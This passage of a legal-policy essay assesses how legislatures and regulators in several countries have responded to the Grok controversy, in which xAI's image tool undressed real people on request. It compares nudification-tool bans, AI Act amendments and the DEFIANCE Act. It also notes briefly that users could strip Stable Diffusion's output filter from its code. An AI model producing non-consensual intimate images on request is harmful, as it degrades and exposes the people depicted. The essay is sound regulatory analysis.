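Just Security argues that rules for online platforms assume that the company provides a service and users provide the content. Authorities can then have the content removed or punish the user. Grok's model produces the content itself, so the article calls for regulators to control what a model can generate and for companies to apply those limits worldwide.

The article also concedes an important point to the other side, that regulators moved quickly on Grok because everybody already agreed that CSAM and non-consensual intimate images were harmful. Regulators only had to apply old prohibitions to a new way of making these images. The article, written early in the controversy, calls this rapid enforcement. That reasonably describes how fast regulators opened investigations, but most of them are still unfinished.

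A defender of existing law could add that some older laws already deal with what a tool can do. Product-liability law compares a design with safer alternatives, and Canada's privacy commissioner recommended that the companies suspend Grok's image tool. These examples are good evidence against the claim that existing law deals only with content, but weaker evidence that the law is effective, since the commissioner could not enforce the recommendation and the companies declined to follow it.

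Mudgway and Lensen argue in *Sexualised deepfakes on X are a sign of things to come* that New Zealand law is well behind. Under the Harmful Digital Communications Act 2015, a victim has to show serious emotional distress, so the case depends on her reaction rather than on what somebody did to her. Protection is even less certain if the image is wholly synthetic. X has signed a voluntary industry code, but the code does not require companies to assess risks before releasing an AI tool. Victims can complain to the Privacy Commissioner, but an investigation can take years and usually brings little compensation.

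The two academics support a proposed bill to criminalise creating, possessing and distributing sexualised deepfakes, but they object that it would punish individuals after the harm is done and not address the company's design choices. They want companies to have a duty to assess risks and prevent predictable misuse.

FIRE's constitutional argument has less force in New Zealand, where courts can't strike down statutes. A duty to assess risks also doesn't ban any particular picture. FIRE could still reply that a company facing a vague duty will block lawful pictures to be safe, which seems likely. That would matter little if the company only stopped users from undressing strangers in photographs, but much more if its filter refused all nudity in art.

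Legislators elsewhere have also focused on individuals. A growing number of countries ban creating or requesting sexual deepfakes of adults as well as sharing them, according to *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly (Bailie, 2026). South Korea's law, among the broadest, carries up to seven years in prison for creating one and up to three for possessing or watching one. Such laws make more of what users do illegal, but they don't settle whether the developer is liable.

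The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Grok Nudify Controversy Is Another Example of the Need for International* (2026) criticizes governments for tackling the same harm separately. It calls for common minimum rules across borders and cites the GDPR as a model. ITIF argues almost the opposite, that countries have different free speech traditions and should enforce their own standards only at home.

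Common rules look feasible for CSAM, which most countries ban, though under different definitions. They look much less feasible for bikini pictures of adults, which are mostly legal even in the United States and England. The GDPR is also an imperfect model, because it is one bloc's law, which foreign companies follow when they want European customers. Shared rules alone would not have solved the worst cross-border problem in the Grok case. The US Justice Department appears to have refused to help France, even though the two countries already have a treaty on sharing evidence.

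### What legislatures have done

*UK's Grok response suggests specific AI legislation remains a distant prospect* (Hersey and Figueiredo, 2026) reported that in January the British government dismissed calls for a general AI law and concentrated on online-safety law. Most other legislatures have also chosen narrow measures. The table gives the likely effect of each measure if it had been in force before the surge.

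| Measure | Key dates | Likely effect on the Grok case |
|---|---|---|
| UK offence of creating or requesting a fake intimate image | In force since 6 February 2026 | More users liable |
| UK ban on nudification tools | In force since 29 June 2026 | Developer possibly liable |
| UK offence on tools made to create CSAM | Became law on 29 April 2026; not in force in August | Little, because Grok is a general tool |
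| UK power to regulate chatbots | Became law on 29 April 2026; needs regulations | Ofcom could have investigated Grok's app |
| EU ban under the AI Act | Provisional deal on 7 May 2026; compliance due by 2 December 2026 | Developer probably liable |
| Canada's Bill C-16 | Introduced on 9 December 2025 | More users liable |
| US DEFIANCE Act | Passed the Senate on 13 January 2026; stalled in the House | Some victims could have sued for a fixed sum |
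| Australia's digital duty of care | Passed in November 2026 | Company obliged to address the tool's risks |

### Banning the tool

The British ban on nudification tools avoids the main difficulty with prosecuting xAI, which is proving what somebody at the company knew. According to the text published by the UK government, it is now a crime in England and Wales to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a program or service for use in generating fake intimate images. Prosecutors must show that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the company had supplied the tool for this use, but they do not have to show that the company intended it. The company can avoid conviction by proving that it "took all reasonable steps" to stop people making such images without consent. The maximum sentence for an individual is three years.

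If the ban had applied on 5 January, xAI would have argued that a reasonable person regards Grok as a general-purpose chatbot. Prosecutors would have pointed to the adult mode and the months of undressing requests, which the account was still granting. The statute does not require making intimate images to be the tool's main use, so a jury might have convicted. The "reasonable steps" defence would probably have failed, because rival chatbots refused similar requests and xAI could have checked Grok's pictures before posting them.

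Many of the account's pictures showed women in bikinis and are probably not intimate images under English law. This matters less for an offence about the tool than for one about individual pictures, since also producing bikini pictures does not legalise a tool that puts strangers in transparent underwear.

A bigger obstacle is that xAI is American, and for conduct abroad the offence covers British nationals and bodies formed under UK law. Prosecutors would have to argue that offering Grok to people in England counts as supplying it there. In *R v Sheppard and Whittle* (2010), the Court of Appeal upheld convictions over racist material on a Californian server because much of the activity had taken place in England. But those defendants wrote and uploaded the material in England, while xAI's engineers mostly worked elsewhere.

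Directors are liable only if they consented to the offence or connived in it, whereas under the 1978 Act on indecent photographs of children they can also be liable for neglect.

The European Union has taken a more direct approach. On 7 May, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to add a ban to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The ban would cover systems that companies market for making CSAM or non-consensual intimate images, as well as systems they market without reasonable measures to prevent such images. The second category would make it hard for xAI to defend itself by arguing that Grok is a general-purpose system. Breaking one of the AI Act's bans can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

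Of the measures in the table, this ban most directly addresses the failure in the Grok case, assuming the final text kept the agreed wording. xAI released an editing tool that undressed people on request, and the ban would have required reasonable safeguards before release. It would still not have covered most bikini pictures, because the agreed text concerns intimate body parts and sexual activity.

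### Chatbots outside the Online Safety Act

Ofcom could not investigate the pictures that Grok's standalone app generated privately, because the Online Safety Act mainly covers material that users share or find through search. Two ministers acknowledged the problem on 2 March in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (Hanson and Levitt, 2026). They described the Act's coverage of AI services as "uneven" and said that a chatbot was unregulated if it drew only on its own model and had no sharing function.

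Ministers asked Parliament for a power to extend the Act to such services by regulation, and Parliament granted it. Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* reports that the amendment creating this power would let ministers change any provision of the Act in relation to illegal AI-generated content. The government can therefore act quickly, but Parliament has much less chance to alter the details than it would with a bill.

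On 18 March the House of Lords voted for a tougher measure, which would make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026), which predicted that the government would resist. Two law firms' accounts of the final Act differ. Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots* (2026) says it contains a chatbot offence, but the summary in Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* (2026) mentions only the offences on image generators, which suggests that the Lords' version did not become law.

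The Ministry of Justice's *Call for evidence launched into online image abuse* (2026) lists "closing loopholes on unregulated chatbots" among the government's achievements. But the power to close them has no effect until a minister makes regulations, and it is not clear that any are in force.

If regulations had applied last December, Ofcom could have demanded a risk assessment for the Grok app and investigated the most explicit pictures. That would have filled a gap, but it might not have produced a quick result. Ofcom already had authority over the @Grok account's posts and has yet to announce a provisional decision about them.

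In the EU, a chatbot has come under the Digital Services Act without a special power of this kind. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reported in August that ChatGPT faced additional obligations under the Act, along with Reddit and Roblox. This supports Kurbalija's view that existing frameworks can adapt. But the strictest duties apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so they don't cover smaller chatbots.

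### No general duty to test

No American federal law appears to require a developer to find out what an image model can generate before releasing it. British and European laws require risk assessments in many cases, but a company can write one without testing anything. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them for "systemic" risks. But its code of practice concentrates on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so a developer could follow it closely and still pay little attention to whether its model will undress people in photos.

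Australia has gone further than most countries. Its new digital duty of care requires AI chatbot providers and social media platforms to address risks from their features and tools, according to Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms*. A Senate committee examined the bill's main provisions, including risk assessments, in *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026). Australia's approach is close to what Mudgway and Lensen want for New Zealand.

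A duty like this would have helped in the Grok case if the regulator had checked the assessment against real tests. xAI had assessed the risk of sexualised deepfakes and rated it as low, and a simple test would have exposed the mistake. A duty to test for CSAM is more difficult because a test that produces CSAM may itself be a crime, so legislators would also have to give testers legal protection.

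### Invented children

The gap in American law for images of children who do not exist comes from the Supreme Court's interpretation of the Constitution in *Ashcroft*, so Congress cannot simply legislate it away. The obscenity statute narrows the gap. In an interview in *The Policy Implications of Grok's 'Mass Digital Undressing Spree'* (Hendrix, 2026), Riana Pfefferkorn said she had seen the Justice Department use that statute in at least half a dozen cases involving wholly AI-generated images. The remaining gap covers private possession at home and images that are not obscene. It made little difference to the Grok surge, which consisted largely of edited photographs of real people.

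### Harms without compensation

American product-liability law may give nothing to the many people in Grok's pictures who suffered distress without a diagnosable illness. The DEFIANCE Act would help some of them by setting the amount of damages in advance. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026) explains that a person shown in a sexually explicit deepfake without her consent could sue anyone who knowingly created or distributed it. She could also sue anyone who requested and received it, or who kept a copy to pass on. She would get $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake was connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. She could instead claim her actual losses and the defendant's profits. Labelling the picture as fake would be no defence, which avoids one of the uncertainties in the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

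These sums could matter even to a company the size of SpaceX. If 1,000 people each won $150,000, the total would be $150 million. But the plaintiffs would have to show that xAI "knowingly" made or shared the pictures. Under the bill, recklessness is enough on the question of consent, but plaintiffs would still have to prove that xAI knew about the pictures when no employee looked at each one. The bill would be much easier to use against the stranger who typed the request.

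The bill extends a 2022 law whose definition of an intimate image generally requires nudity or sexual activity. The student whose photograph strangers edited would therefore have no claim under the bill for the bikini picture, and perhaps none for the one with dental floss.

The House had still not voted on the DEFIANCE Act when Paris Hilton returned to the Capitol on 17 November to lobby for it (CBS News, *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*, 2026). Fight for the Future warns on its campaign page, *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, that supporters will have to start again if the House adjourns in December without voting.

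Canada's Bill C-16, as the government introduced it, would extend the existing crime of distributing intimate images without consent to realistic sexual deepfakes. That change would have made it easier to prosecute Canadians who shared nude pictures from Grok. The bill would not give victims compensation or set design standards for developers, and its definition would exclude most bikini pictures.

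Britain is the only one of these countries that seems to be looking directly at pictures like the bikini edits. On 2 December the Ministry of Justice began an eight-week call for evidence on images that people use to degrade or humiliate women, including AI-altered images and images that are not intimate. This suggests the government is not confident that existing law covers them. FIRE's warning about overreach is most persuasive here, because "degrading" is much vaguer than "nude", and a badly worded offence could cover a satirical picture of a prime minister in a bikini.

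### Models with no operator

Every measure that forces a company to change its service requires a company that runs the service. Some developers publish their model's weights, which anyone can then download and run on a home computer. The first public version of Stable Diffusion came with a filter on finished pictures, but users could remove it from the code. Users can also train the model further on a few dozen pictures and share the resulting add-on. Nobody can recall the copies, and investigators have no central logs to request.

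Such a model still leaves several people or businesses who might be liable:

- The original developer published the model, but may have had no idea how a stranger would later modify it.
- Whoever adapted the model for sexual images is a better target, but is often anonymous.
- A website that hosts the adapted model can take it down.
- A business may sell access to the model through an app. Pfefferkorn says that nudification apps mostly use an openly available model, usually Stable Diffusion 1.5, and collectively earn millions of dollars.
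- The user makes the picture.

ITIF suggests putting pressure on the payment companies, advertisers and hosting providers that these apps depend on. That is a sensible way to deal with businesses that sell subscriptions, but it does nothing about someone who runs a free model on their own computer.

The new British offence on CSAM tools goes further because it covers possession. Under the version of the Act that the UK government has published, possessing a program made or adapted for creating CSAM carries a maximum sentence of five years. Police who found such a program on a laptop could charge the owner even if he or she had deleted every picture. The operator of a website that stores other people's uploads is not liable until it learns that it is storing such a program, and must then remove it promptly. An ordinary image model stays legal even if somebody could misuse it, because it wasn't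 made or adapted for CSAM. The separate ban on nudification tools does not cover possession, so a person could legally keep a downloaded nudifier for pictures of adults, though using it on somebody without consent would be a crime.

The harder problem is finding the offender. A company that hosts a model can detect and report suspicious requests, but when someone runs a model on a home computer, no company sees the requests. Police traced Steven Anderegg only because he allegedly sent pictures through Instagram and Meta reported the account.

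xAI ran Grok's image tools itself, so downloadable models do not explain what happened on X. Counts from January also suggest that most users would not have switched to such models or to other sites if Grok's rules had been stricter, which weakens the objection that stricter rules would only have sent them elsewhere. Genevieve Oh's figures put Grok's output at 17 to 85 times that of five other leading websites combined, although those sites were already available. The comparison is rough and leaves out images that people made on their own computers. Still, many users seem to have digitally undressed strangers because it took only one public reply.

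### Would a new law have acted sooner?

In June 2025, the British Parliament passed a law making it an offence to create or request a fake intimate image, but the government had not brought the offence into force when the surge began. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) recounts that some people accused ministers of delaying, and that the Grok controversy prompted the government to act. The offence took effect on 6 February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Provisions regarding intimate image-related offences in Data (Use and Access) Act* (2026), more than five weeks after the surge started.

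Larger statutes take even longer. The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, and Woodhouse (2026), in *The Online Safety Act*, expects full implementation by mid-2027. In the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026), the chair noted that Ofcom had found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the child-safety duties began. Those duties cover different content from Grok's, but the finding suggests that a duty may not work as soon as it applies.

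Even the fastest enforcement would have come too late for most of the people in the pictures. Indonesia blocked Grok ten days after the surge began, and by then the account had posted more than four million images. To prevent something that quick, a law has to change what the company does before release, which depends on the penalty it expects:

expected penalty = chance of a penalty × size of the penalty

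Suppose that adding proper safeguards would cost a company $20 million in lost growth. A 1% chance of a $500 million fine has an expected cost of only $5 million, so a company that cared only about money would take the risk. If the chance were 10%, the expected cost would be $50 million, and the company would add the safeguards. Raising the maximum fine tenfold would in theory have the same effect, but only if the company believed that somebody would impose it.

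SpaceX estimated its Grok-related legal risk at more than €460 million, which suggests that the possible penalties were already large. The British ban on nudification tools and the EU's amendment could make a penalty more likely, because authorities would not have to prove what an employee knew about a particular picture. Giving regulators more investigators, or the power to impose a temporary restriction during an investigation, might raise the chance of a penalty by as much.
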